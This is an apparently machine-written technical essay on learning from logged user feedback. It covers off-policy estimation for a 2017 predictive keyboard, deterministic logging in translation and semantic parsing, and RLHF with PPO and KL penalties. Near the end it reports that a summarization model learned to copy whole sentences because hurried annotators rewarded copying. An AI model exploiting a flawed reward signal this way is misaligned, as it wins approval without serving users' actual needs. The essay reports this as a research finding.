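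The researchers split the data into five parts and estimated the reward on each part using weights fitted on the other four. The full model had the highest estimated reward, followed by a version that could adjust only the temperature, then an unadjusted baseline. The conference paper gives the baseline's temperature as 1, while Arnold gives it as 0.5, the logging policy's setting. The full model ranks above the baseline either way, since Arnold and colleagues tested both temperatures in the workshop version and found that 0.5 beat 1 and the fitted model beat both.

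The fitted weight on the 5-gram model's log probability was 2.04, almost the same as the logging policy's 2. The fitted model differed mainly in how it weighted different kinds of words. Long words got a weight of 0.92, which multiplies their chances by 2.5. If the 5-gram model gives "place" twice the probability of "atmosphere", the logging policy would show "place" four times as often, and the fitted model only 1.6 times as often. Pronouns had the highest weight of any part of speech, 1.68, and punctuation the lowest, −1.16.

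Some of these preferences are more reliable than others. The long-word weight varied little between the five fits, with a standard deviation of 0.14, but the weight for particles averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 1.00, so the fits provide almost no evidence about particles. The reason for the preferences is also uncertain. People writing a colourful review for a bonus may want longer words than they would in a text message, and accepting a long word saves more typing. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that their data can't separate phrases accepted for convenience from those accepted for their ideas. The reward also misses ideas that writers took from a suggestion without tapping it. One participant valued the phrases "more as a jumping off point than word for word".

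### A gain estimated from the log

The researchers never showed the learned model's suggestions to new writers, so the gain is an estimate. Clipping can't inflate that gain, because it can lower only the new model's score; the logging policy's importance weights are all 1. The ranking also stayed the same across a wide range of caps on the weights.

The amount of data is a bigger concern. The workshop version proves a bound on the error of the clipped estimate:

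$$B M \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Theta|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible reward, $M$ the cap, $|\Theta|$ the number of models under comparison and $\delta$ the accepted chance of being wrong. With $B = 6$, $M = 10$, all 29,958 suggestions, a single model and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.47 words per suggestion, nearly four times the average reward of 0.125. It grows further when a search compares many models. Such bounds allow for the worst case, and the real error was probably much smaller, but this one can't establish the gain. It also assumes that the log entries are independent, whereas these came from 74 people, each of whom saw hundreds of suggestions in a single review.

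The size of the gain is hard to determine from the published results. In Arnold's graph, the estimated rewards run from about 1.5 to 3.5 "words accepted per suggestion offered", but the logging policy's true figure is 0.125. The averages may include only suggestions from which the writer accepted at least one word, since 3,745 words divided by 2,099 such suggestions is 1.78, which is within the graph's range. Leaving out the other suggestions would multiply every estimate by the same factor and keep their order unchanged.

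The comparison also leaves out the keyboard that most people have, which always shows its most likely words. The workshop version says the method can't evaluate such a keyboard because it is not random. Strictly, only the logging policy has to be random, but a sampled six-word phrase would seldom match the most likely one exactly, so few log entries would count towards the estimate.

The fitted model treats all writers as having the same preferences. Some writers built nearly their whole review from suggestions, and others used very few. Only accepted words affect the weights, so the model mostly reflects the preferences of heavy users. Someone who accepted 60 words had roughly ten times the influence of someone who accepted six, though the second person's suggestions may need the most improvement. Each person wrote only one review, which also left little data for fitting individual preferences.

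### Three phrases competing for one tap

The method treats the three phrases on the screen as if the keyboard had offered them separately. But a writer can accept only one, so whether a phrase is accepted depends on the other two.

Suppose every phrase is either appealing or dull, and the logging policy makes each of the three phrases on a screen appealing with probability 0.1. A writer who sees an appealing phrase accepts it, choosing at random if there are several, and never accepts a dull one. Appealing phrases rarely appear together under the logging policy, so writers accept 90% of the ones they see. Under a new policy that shows only appealing phrases, each phrase has an importance weight of 1/0.1 = 10, which is within the cap, and the estimated acceptance rate is 0.1 × 0.90 × 10 = 0.90 per phrase. The estimate for the whole screen is therefore 2.7 acceptances, although a writer can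 accept at most one.

McInerney, Brost and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions*, studied the same independence assumption in music streaming, where a listener who skips one track is more likely to skip the next. They point out that if items influence each other, an estimate that treats them as independent stays biased however large the log, while appearing more and more precise. Their method tracks how each reaction depends on the one before, which suits a playlist better than three alternatives on one screen.

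An engineer could avoid the bias by treating the whole screen as a single output, but then the weights of the three phrases multiply, so three weights of 5 give the screen a weight of 125. The pseudoinverse estimator, from *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016), avoids this multiplication by using only the probabilities of the items in individual positions. It is unbiased if the reward for the screen is a sum of separate contributions from each position, a condition that *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) describes as unrealistic. A keyboard clearly violates it, since a second appealing phrase adds little once the writer has found one. In the example above, the pseudoinverse estimate is 2.5 acceptances per screen, hardly better than 2.7.

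Arnold and colleagues tried a version that accounted for all three phrases but could not settle how to update the probabilities of the two the writer did not accept. Their simpler version may still correctly rank models that differ mainly in the quality of single phrases. But it does not reward variety, so a model that offers three near-copies of a good phrase can score as well as one that offers three different good phrases.

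### Whether the problem is convex

The function being maximized is not concave in general, although the workshop version says it is and the conference paper describes the optimization as "convex and differentiable". If it were concave, BFGS would be certain to find the best weights, because a concave function is shaped like a dome and any peak is the highest one.

The *logarithm* of a phrase's probability is concave in the weights of a log-linear model. The clipped IPS estimate adds up the probabilities themselves, and a sum of such terms can have several peaks. (Clipping also puts a corner in the function wherever an importance weight reaches the cap, so it isn't differentiable everywhere either.)

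A small example with the long-word weight $\theta$ as the only adjustable number shows how this happens. In one context the logging policy, with $\theta = 0$, makes each word long with probability 0.953, and in another with probability 0.047. In each context it shows a two-word phrase with one long and one short word, and the writer accepts both words. Either phrase is most probable when long and short words are equally likely, which takes $\theta = -3$ in the first context and $\theta = 3$ in the second:

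| $\theta$ | Importance weight, first phrase | Importance weight, second phrase | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5.5 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

There are two peaks with a valley between them, and all the weights are below the cap. With a third accepted phrase, one peak could be higher than the other, and a hill-climbing routine might still end on the lower one.

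Later work found the same problem more generally. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions in which expected reward is not concave. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that the IPS objective for a log-linear policy can have local peaks whose number grows exponentially with the number of actions, even in a single context.

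One remedy is to maximize a sum of log-probabilities, each multiplied by a non-negative weight that depends on the reward. This function is concave, but it no longer estimates the reward. In the example, equal weights for both phrases put its single peak at $\theta = 0$, where the estimated reward is at the bottom of the valley. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) uses such a substitute for non-negative rewards and notes that negative rewards bring back the original difficulties. Even so, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) reports that log-likelihood objectives consistently outperformed more sophisticated estimators on data sets with up to a million actions. With that many choices, finding a good maximum was a greater obstacle than estimating rewards accurately.

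The error probably mattered little for the 2017 keyboard. At worst, BFGS missed a better set of weights. The researchers evaluated the fitted model on held-out data, so its estimated gain doesn't depend on whether BFGS found the global maximum.

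## Learning when the system always shows its best guess

The 2017 keyboard drew its phrases at random, but few commercial systems do. A company that runs a translation service wants to show each user its best translation, and a random draw would sometimes produce a worse one. Such systems therefore usually show the output to which the model assigns the highest probability. Engineers call this *deterministic logging*, because the logging policy always gives the same output in the same context.

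Adding a little randomness helps less than one might expect. The simplest method, ε-greedy, shows the usual output most of the time and otherwise picks among all the alternatives with equal probability. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) considers a system with 20 possible actions that explores 10% of the time. Each alternative has a propensity of 0.005, so it can get a weight of up to 200. If a new policy agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts at random, the effective sample size is 1% of the log, or about 1,000 for a log of 100,000 entries. The paper recommends randomizing only among plausible alternatives, which matters even more for text because nearly all the alternatives are nonsense.

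### Setting the propensity to one

Under deterministic logging, the output shown had a propensity of 1 and every other output had a propensity of 0. The importance weight is then just the new policy's own probability of the logged output, and IPS becomes

$$\hat V_{DPM}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) calls this *deterministic propensity matching*. An engineer can compute it from any log of outputs and rewards, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average reward because, as with the keyboard that always showed A, every output the old system did not show is counted as earning zero reward.

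No calculation on the log alone can fill this gap. Suppose a keyboard offers "Kind regards" in every work email and "Cheers" in every message to a friend. The log records how often people accept each phrase in its usual place, so it would look the same whether people would always or never accept "Cheers" in a work email. Langford, Strehl and Wortman, in *Exploration Scavenging*, found that evaluating a new policy can be impossible when the old one chose its outputs according to the context. If the old system ignored the context, for instance by showing two phrases in turn, its log can be enough even without randomness, but a system that predicts text has to use the context.

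Software updates can provide some variation in what the system shows. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) considers a system that always shows one output on the first day and another on the second. It proves that engineers can treat the log as if the system had chosen between the two at random, as long as the contexts and users on both days are alike. The engineers estimate each output's propensity from how often it appeared over the whole period, and set a minimum propensity so that no weight becomes too large. Like clipping, this minimum makes rarely shown outputs look worse than they are.

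Lawrence and colleagues ruled out this approach for translation because commercial translation systems rarely changed. Cursor's Tab model changes every few hours, but Strehl and colleagues also assumed that successive versions did not depend on the data used to evaluate new policies. A company that trains each version on the previous version's log breaks this assumption.

### Exploration from varied inputs

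Lawrence and colleagues argued that a model can still learn from a deterministic log because sentences share words. The German word "Bank", for example, can mean a bank or a bench, and a system may translate it differently in different sentences, depending on the words around it. A model that applies what it learns about a word to every sentence can compare the rewards of the two translations, so varied inputs can partly replace random choice. They offered this *implicit exploration* as a conjecture and did not prove it. An earlier advertising study had seen a similar effect from the variety of users and web pages.

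They avoid the impossibility result by assuming that a word's reward in one sentence helps to predict its reward in another. This assumption doesn't help with words the system never produces, and it can also mislead. If the system writes "bench" mostly in short, easy sentences that users would rate highly anyway, the model will attribute the high ratings to the word. The Bing advertising logs could mislead in the same way.

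### A log of three translations

Even if the log is varied enough, the policy with the highest score may be a bad one. Suppose a log holds translations of three different sentences, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.1. The table compares four policies by the probabilities they give to the three logged translations:

| Policy | Probabilities | Plain score | Self-normalised | Average reward subtracted |
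|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole log | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Drop the bad translation | 1, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Keep only the best | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Barely keep the best | 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The plain score is highest for the policy that copies the whole log, including the translation with a reward of 0.1. Any positive reward, however small, raises the probability of the logged output. Even a reward of zero would not lower the probability of the bad translation, because its entry would drop out of the sum.

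Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights, so giving probability to a bad translation now lowers the score. But it overcorrects, because dropping the translation with a reward of 0.7 also raises the score. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that the score reaches its maximum once a policy gives some probability to at least one of the best-rated outputs and none to any logged output with a lower rating. A probability of 1% is enough, as the last row shows. Engineers can avoid this by checking the model on separate data during training and stopping early.

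A simpler method is to subtract a *reward baseline*. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 turns the three rewards into 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. Training then makes the first two translations more probable and the third less probable, and the best of the four policies is the one that drops only the bad translation.

With either remedy, the probability taken from the bad translation may go to something worse. A reward model like the one in the doubly robust method addresses this by predicting a reward for every possible output. If it predicts 0.6 for another translation of the third sentence and 0 for a garbled one, training favours the first. In the ordinary doubly robust method, the log can correct the reward model's mistakes, but here it can correct only the predictions for outputs the system showed. The engineer has to trust the reward model for all other outputs.

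Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler tested these remedies by adapting two translation systems to new material, one to TED talks and the other to news. They simulated user rewards by comparing each logged translation with a human one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases two translations share. On the talks, the starting system scored 22.8. Self-normalised training on about 122,000 logged translations added 0.7 points, and the best version with a reward estimator added 2.0. Training on the human translations themselves added 2.8. On news, the two methods using logged translations added 0.9 and 1.1 points, while training on human translations again added 2.8.

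Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the experiment on talks with a system that drew its translations at random and logged the probability of each one. The best gain was 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 from deterministic logs, so they concluded that deterministic logging was acceptable. But their simulated users always gave the same translation the same score, which real users do not.

### Star ratings and searches on eBay

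Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried these methods on feedback from eBay shoppers. eBay translated English product titles into Spanish, and shoppers who moved the mouse over a title could see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. They gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and 58% of the titles averaged five stars.

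The ratings were unreliable. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their averages did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be perfect). The annotators also agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (an agreement score, κ, of 0.12). One title, for a packet of bean seeds, got one star from shoppers and an average of 4.7 from the annotators. Nobody had told the shoppers what the stars meant, and they may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience with the seller.

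The researchers also collected implicit feedback from searches. When a shopper searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the system stored it with the query. After removing cases where the query had probably gone wrong, the researchers had 164,065 records. They scored each translated title by the share of the query's words it contained. For example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that included "bicicleta" but used "cerradura", another word for a lock, so the title scored 0.5. (The paper's formula divides by the length of the title, but this example divides by the length of the query.) The log contained only clicked titles, so the reward depended on the shoppers' choice of search words.

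The starting model had learned from 2.7 million pairs of sentences, none of them product titles. The table gives its BLEU score on 1,000 test titles after different kinds of training:

| Training | Star ratings | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Deterministic propensity matching, self-normalised | 28.19 | |
| The same, with the ratings shuffled | 28.19 | |
| With a reward estimator | 28.41 | |
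| Plain imitation of all logged translations | 31.98 | 31.89 |
| Imitation plus a reward for similarity to the logged translation | 34.47 | 34.39 |
| The same, using only five-star titles or full query matches | 34.35 | 34.17 |
| The same, using a random selection of equal size | 34.16 | 34.13 |
| Imitation plus a reward for each word from the query | | 34.52 |

Deterministic propensity matching did no better with the real star ratings than with shuffled ones, so the model learned nothing useful from the ratings. The reward estimator did not help because its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the ratings. It overrated translations with serious faults, so training the model to maximize its estimates raised the estimated reward but not the translation quality.

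Treating the logged translations as correct answers worked much better, and using only the well-rated ones made no significant difference. Kreutzer and colleagues were surprised at how hard this simple method was to beat. Most of its gain probably came from the translations themselves, which eBay's production system had produced. They contained 65% of the words in shoppers' queries, compared with 46% for the starting model's translations. A company that retrained its production system on that system's own output could not expect the same gain.

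The search words did add something. The model rewarded for each query word included 68% of them, more than the production system did. For example, it learned to translate make-up "brushes" as "brochas", the word shoppers used, where the starting model had written "galletas" (biscuits). In the same title, however, it translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means an institution. The 68% also partly reflects that the model was trained to include query words, and its BLEU score was only 0.13 points above that of the best other model trained on the search log. The researchers had to combine the reward with imitation, because a model trained on the reward alone would have written only the query words.

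A simulation with accurate rewards suggests that the noisy ratings were the main problem. When the researchers scored the starting model's translations against human ones, deterministic propensity matching raised BLEU from 28.4 to 30.2, and adding a reward estimator raised it to 31.1. Plain training on the human translations gave 31.7. The gain disappeared when the rewards were shuffled.

### Eight hundred rated translations

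The next question was whether more careful raters would do better. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 16 students with good German and English rate 800 translations on a five-point scale. Another 14 compared the same translations in pairs.

The agreement figures given earlier, 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for pairs, cover only this study's most consistent raters. Across all raters, agreement was 0.23 for five-point ratings and 0.24 for pairs. Adjusting for some people giving higher marks than others raised the five-point figure to 0.28. The researchers then dropped people who often contradicted themselves when they saw the same item twice, which left eight of the 16 students in the five-point group and five of the 14 in the pairs group. When they instead removed the translations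 that raters disagreed about most, agreement was slightly higher for pairs, at 0.35 against 0.32. The study is therefore weak evidence that five-point ratings are more reliable.

They were more useful for training, though. The researchers fitted one reward model to each kind of feedback and used it to train a translation model:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Directly on the logged ratings | 27.5 |
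| Reward model fitted to pairs | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to five-point ratings | 28.1 |

Training on human translations of the same kind of material could have added about seven points. Replacing the students' ratings with automatic scores raised the result only from 28.1 to 28.2, so the students' disagreements did little harm, and dropping the inconsistent raters did not raise BLEU further. With unlimited automatic scores, the model reached 32.5, which suggests that the small number of ratings was the main limit. The reward models also relied on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, so the gain did not come from the 800 rated translations alone.

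### Credit for the correct parts

A single rating for a whole output doesn't show which words were wrong. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (2018), Lawrence and Riezler collected more detailed feedback for a semantic parser, a model that turns questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for a map database. Few people can read such queries, so software converted each one into short statements, such as the name of the town, which users marked as right or wrong. Nine people checked 995 queries, averaging 16 seconds per query, and marked 531 as completely correct. The software then matched each judgment to the query tokens it concerned.

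The researchers also simulated feedback on 22,765 queries by comparing them with the correct ones. The starting parser had an F1 score of 57.45 out of 100 (a measure that combines how many questions it answered correctly with how many of its answers were correct). The table shows the improvement in points:

| Training | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
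| Imitating only fully correct queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Deterministic propensity matching | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| The same, self-normalised | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Credit for each correct token | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| The same, self-normalised | +0.99 | +6.96 |

Imitation was again hard to beat. In the larger test it did better than deterministic propensity matching, with or without self-normalisation, and only the methods that gave credit for each token outperformed it. Those methods could use the partly correct queries, which imitation threw away. Most of the improvements came from choosing a better label for what the user wanted to find. For a question about florists in Manchester, the starting parser searched for retail land, while the trained one searched for florists' shops.

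These better methods are close to imitation. They raise the log-probability of each token that users approved. Lawrence and Riezler (2018) note in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* that the methods ignore the wrong tokens. The self-normalisation was also approximate. Recalculating the sum of the weights after every update would have been too slow, so the researchers did it four times per pass through the data. Between recalculations the sum is a constant, which changes the size of each training step but not its direction, so it can't make the parser avoid badly rated outputs as full self-normalisation does. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledged that their version lacked the formal justification of the original and relied on their finding that it worked in practice.

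### Choosing prompts from a log

More recent work applies off-policy learning to the prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. Kiyohara and colleagues, who weight groups of similar sentences, give several reasons for this. The language model keeps its safety training, the policy that chooses the prompt can be small and need little compute, and a company can use the method even if it can access the language model only through another company's service.

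Their method also needs less variety in the log. Ordinary IPS requires the old policy to have had some chance of choosing every prompt the new one might choose, but this method requires only that the old policy could have led to a similar sentence. Suppose adding "thrilling" or "suspense" to a request for a film description leads to much the same text. A click on a description written with the first word is then evidence about the second, even if the old policy never used it. This resembles the argument that varied inputs provide exploration, but with an explicit measure of similarity. An engineer can reduce the bias from grouping sentences by making the groups smaller, but this makes the weights larger.

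In their test with film descriptions, the policy chose among 1,000 prompts and learned from 50,000 log entries, with rewards from a model fitted to film ratings. The fivefold gain they report means that the policy's improvement over descriptions written without a prompt was five times the average improvement from other methods. The log came from an old policy that chose prompts at random, favouring those it expected to do well, so the test does not cover a product that always uses the same prompt. That product's log would still contain some variety if the language model sampled its words, because the same prompt would then produce different sentences.

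## How RLHF works and what it shares with counterfactual learning

The direct method fits a reward model to logged feedback, then uses its predictions to evaluate policies that no user has seen. RLHF is similar, but its reward model usually learns from paid annotators and is used to train a language model as well as to evaluate one. RLHF also uses importance weights, which IPS applies to users' reactions, but only later, when the language model learns from text generated by a slightly older version of itself.

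### From comparisons to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. For each prompt, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into rewards. It assumes that each answer has a reward and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

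$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With equal rewards the chance is 50%, with a difference of 1 it is 73%, and with a difference of 2 it is 88%.

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of word probabilities. If $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for the pair is

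$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

A model that scores the preferred answer 2 points higher has a loss of 0.13, and one that scores it 2 points lower has a loss of 2.13.

Only the differences between these rewards count, so they have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that answers written by the contractors average zero. An acceptance rate does have a natural zero, so if users accept a phrase 10% of the time, the engineer learns something about that phrase alone. In a comparison, people may prefer B to A even if they want neither.

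InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is roughly 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, close to the figures for the most consistent translation raters. An earlier OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), asked annotators to pick the best of four texts because people had found it hard to give consistent numerical scores. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices, where guessing would give 25%, but they agreed with the hired annotators on only 38% in one task and 46% in another. Kreutzer and colleagues criticize researchers' "blanket statements" about the advantages of comparisons, since five-point ratings seemed at least as reliable in their own translation study.

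### The policy gradient

The reward model can score any answer, so the developers no longer need a person to judge each one. They now want to adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher average reward. With the *policy gradient*, they do this by trial and error. The language model writes some answers, the reward model scores them, and each update changes the log-probability of an answer in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward the model earns in that context:

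$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The keyboard shows phrase A with probability 0.8 and phrase B with probability 0.2. If their acceptance rates, 0.1 and 0.3, serve as rewards, the average reward is 0.14, so A has an advantage of −0.04 and B has an advantage of 0.16. In 100 samples, the update lowers A's log-probability about 80 times and raises B's about 20 times, but each increase is four times as large as each decrease. B therefore becomes more likely, even though the keyboard shows it less often than A.

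The advantage is the reward minus the baseline from the previous section. In InstructGPT, a second network that starts as a copy of the reward model estimates this baseline, the average reward. So far, the method needs no importance weights because the current model generated the samples, so every weight would be 1.

### PPO's clipped ratio

Generating text takes a lot of computing, so developers want to make several updates from each batch of samples. After the first update the samples are slightly off-policy. The algorithm used for InstructGPT, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), corrects for this with importance weights. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

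$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is one token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the samples. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ with the nearest endpoint, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2.

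In this example, each of the keyboard's phrases counts as a single token. B has a positive advantage, so the objective grows as the probability of B rises from 0.2 to 0.24, and then stops growing. For A, which has a negative advantage, the objective stops growing once A's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.64. If an update made A more likely instead, the minimum would keep the unclipped term, so the mistake would count in full. After a few updates, the model writes new samples and its current probabilities become the old ones. If B's probability grew by 20% in every round, it would take about seven rounds to get from 0.2 to 0.65.

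Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robots and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Without any limit on the ratio, the average score was −0.39, because the policy trained on one robot did far worse than random movement. With clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the average was 0.82. Penalizing the KL divergence between the new and old policies scored 0.74 at best.

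*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the clip only removes the incentive to move the probabilities further. Updates for other tokens can still push a ratio past the limit, because all tokens share the same parameters.

### The KL penalty and the best policy

PPO limits how far the model moves in one round, but over many rounds it could end up anywhere, including places where the reward model's scores mean little. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward of each output:

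$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(x,y), \qquad \rho(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An output loses some of its reward if it is more probable under $\pi$ than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over the model's outputs, is the *KL divergence* of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much the divergence reduces the reward.

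The policy with the highest penalized reward has a simple formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few steps. In a given context, the average penalized reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho(x,y)\big]$$

Writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ lets us combine the two terms into one logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

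The denominator would be a policy if its values added up to 1. They add up to some other number, $Z(x)$, so we divide by it and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The average penalized reward is then $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

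For the keyboard, let the reference model give A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with rewards of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$. A gets 0.8 × $e^1$ = 2.17 and B gets 0.2 × $e^3$ = 4.02. Dividing by their sum, 6.19, gives 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. The table compares this policy with some alternatives:

| Probability of B | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference model) | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 |
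| 0.65 (best policy) | 0.230 | 0.047 | 0.182 |
| 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.083 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.161 | 0.139 |

Always showing B gets the most reward from users, but after the penalty it does slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. The result depends heavily on $\beta$, with B rising to only 0.23 when $\beta = 1$ but to 0.93 when $\beta = 0.05$.

Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In their task of continuing a story in a cheerful tone, annotators judged only the tone, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. PPO only approximates the best policy. In a test where the researchers could estimate the optimum, a large gap remained after two million samples, though further training mostly closed it.

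The KL divergence also indicates how useful an old log would be. If the reference model is the logging policy, the divergence is the average logarithm of the importance weight over the new policy's outputs. For the cheerful stories, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10, so a typical 24-token continuation was $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under the tuned model as under the original. By comparison, the 2017 keyboard study capped its importance weights at 10. An IPS estimate of the tuned model's reward from the original model's log would be useless. RLHF avoids this problem by using a reward model to score new samples.

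### The same formula for a writer

The formula for the best policy has the same form as the 2017 model of a simulated writer, $a_j = p_j \exp(D_j)/Z$. Both multiply a starting probability by the exponential of an output's desirability, then rescale the results to add up to 1. A desirability of 2 corresponds to a reward of 0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

But $a_j$ is the probability that a person accepts a phrase, and $\pi^*$ is the probability with which a system should produce it. Arnold and colleagues assumed that the formula describes how people behave, whereas in RLHF it follows from the choice to penalize KL divergence. The writer model is closer to Bradley-Terry, which also describes a person choosing. If a writer was equally likely to type either of two phrases and accepted one of them, the two models give the same probabilities.

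### Where the two methods match

The table pairs the parts of counterfactual learning with their counterparts in RLHF:

| Counterfactual learning | RLHF | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Probability under the model version that wrote the sample | Exact |
| Importance weight | PPO's probability ratio | Exact for one token, given the text before it |
| Cap on importance weights | PPO's clip | Exact for positive advantages only |
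| Penalty for leaving the logging policy | KL penalty | Loose |
| Reward estimator | Reward model | Close, but trained on comparisons |
| Reward baseline | Average reward, subtracted to get the advantage | Exact |

For a sample with a positive advantage, PPO's term simplifies to $A \min(w, 1+\varepsilon)$, which is clipped IPS with a cap of 1.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For a negative advantage, it becomes $A \max(w, 1-\varepsilon)$, which gives the weight a floor but no cap. This case did not arise in the 2017 study because its rewards were never negative. In both methods, clipping can only lower the objective, so it makes the estimate pessimistic.

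The keyboard study's cap could keep the new model close to the old one because the log, and therefore the logging policy, stayed the same throughout training. PPO replaces its old policy every round, so RLHF also needs the KL penalty. This penalty resembles the one London and Sandler proposed, which discourages parameters from moving away from those of the logging policy. But theirs compensates for having little data about outputs the old system rarely showed, while the KL penalty mainly guards against a reward model that may be wrong about unfamiliar text.

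In RLHF, one model often serves as both logging policy and reference model. For InstructGPT, the model trained on the contractors' examples wrote most of the answers that the contractors later compared, and it was also the reference model in the KL penalty.

### Where they differ

In the keyboard study, the model learned from people who were using its suggestions. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may misread what the customer wanted. The tuned model reflects the preferences of a small group of people. Those preferences generalize to some extent. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on.

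Paid annotators can also judge by the wrong standard. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and it learned to copy whole sentences from them. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers suspected annotators were checking quickly for copied sentences, which are rarely inaccurate. A user who needed a summary might have chosen differently.

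A keyboard user reacts to what is on the screen and keeps writing, while an annotator compares several complete answers. Annotators judge every item, so missing feedback is not a problem, but they don't have to use the answers they choose.

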